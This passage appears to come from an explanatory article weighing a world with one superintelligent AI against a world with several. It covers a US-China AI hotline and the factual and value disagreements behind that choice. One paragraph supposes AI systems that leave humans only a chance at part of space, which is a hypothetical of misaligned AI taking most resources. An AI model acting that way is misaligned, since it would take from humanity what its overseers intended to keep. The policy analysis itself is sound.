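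As of December 2026, the two governments have agreed on a way to talk and on a principle for military AI. The plan in *AI 2040* would require them to count each other's chips and inspect each other's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A hotline could still make a later treaty easier by giving officials practice with smaller problems.

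### Disagreements about facts and values

Many of the disagreements about whether one powerful AI would be better than several are about facts. People differ on how hard alignment is, whether AIs would fail together, whether attack will be easier than defence, and how often powerful people would abuse a superintelligence. They also disagree about whether there is a race to superintelligence that needs stopping. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race, while many people in the American debate assume that it is.

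Researchers can already study some of these questions, such as whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, and whether new AIs help hackers more than the people defending against them. Other questions may stay open until it is too late to choose between a world with one powerful AI and a world with many. For example, nobody can test how a government would behave with a superintelligence that no other country could match unless that government actually has one.

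Even with better evidence, people could still disagree about which world is better because they value different things. In the earlier case, three AIs give humans a 31% chance of at least a third of space and an average share of 18%. Someone who only wants humanity to be safe and prosperous would find this about as good as a single AI that gives humans a 30% chance of getting all of space. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy people would much prefer the single AI.

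People also disagree about how much freedom to give up for a better chance of survival. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agreed with him might accept a single AI under a dictator if that made extinction less likely. Others would take a somewhat higher risk of extinction to avoid permanent tyranny.

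Finally, the comparison depends on whose interests count. An official in Beijing could agree with an American official about every probability and still prefer several AIs, including one that answered to China, to a single AI that faithfully served Washington.
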